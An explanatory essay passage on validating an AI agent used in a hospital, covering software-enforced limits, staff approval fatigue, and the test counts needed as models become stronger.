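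Ordinary software can enforce the permissions and the booking limit whichever model the agent uses, so most of the evidence for them still applies after a model update. The software can also count failed attempts. Recognising a new symptom in a patient's message takes judgement, so the hospital would have to retest that for each new model.

Even with these limits, the agent may be bad at arranging follow-up, so the hospital still has to test that. Permitted actions can also do harm. Staff can cancel a booking at the wrong clinic, but if nobody notices for a month, a patient with cancer has lost a month of treatment. An agent that hands decisions back too often is also risky, because staff who have to approve 200 steps a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

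### Whether stronger models need less validation

Someone who trusts general tests of ability could argue that most use-by-use validation will become unnecessary as models improve. Stronger models tend to fail less often, and once a model's failure rate is low enough in every use, the mix of uses no longer matters. Stronger models can also do more of the testing, such as writing test cases, simulating patients and judging answers.

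The opposing argument is that progress makes use-by-use validation impossible. People give a better model more varied and difficult work, including work that few experts can check. Total failures can increase even as the failure rate falls, since a model that is ten times as reliable but does 20 times as much work produces twice as many failures. Rarer failures also take more tests to rule out. Showing that each of 200 uses fails less than once in 10,000 cases would take six million tests without a failure.

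However, the six million tests are necessary only if the acceptance criterion becomes stricter. If one serious error in 1,000 signed letters was acceptable before, it may still be acceptable with a better model, which is more likely to pass the same tests. For everyday uses in which mistakes do little harm, the optimists are probably right that general tests and users' complaints will be enough.

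The criterion for the model does become stricter if the hospital trusts it enough to stop checking its drafts. Suppose doctors reliably catch five-sixths of the serious errors in drafts. To keep the serious error rate in signed letters below 0.1%, the hospital needs a rate below 0.6% in drafts, which takes about 500 tests without a serious error to support. Without the doctors' check, the drafts have to meet the 0.1% limit, and the hospital needs 3,000 such tests.
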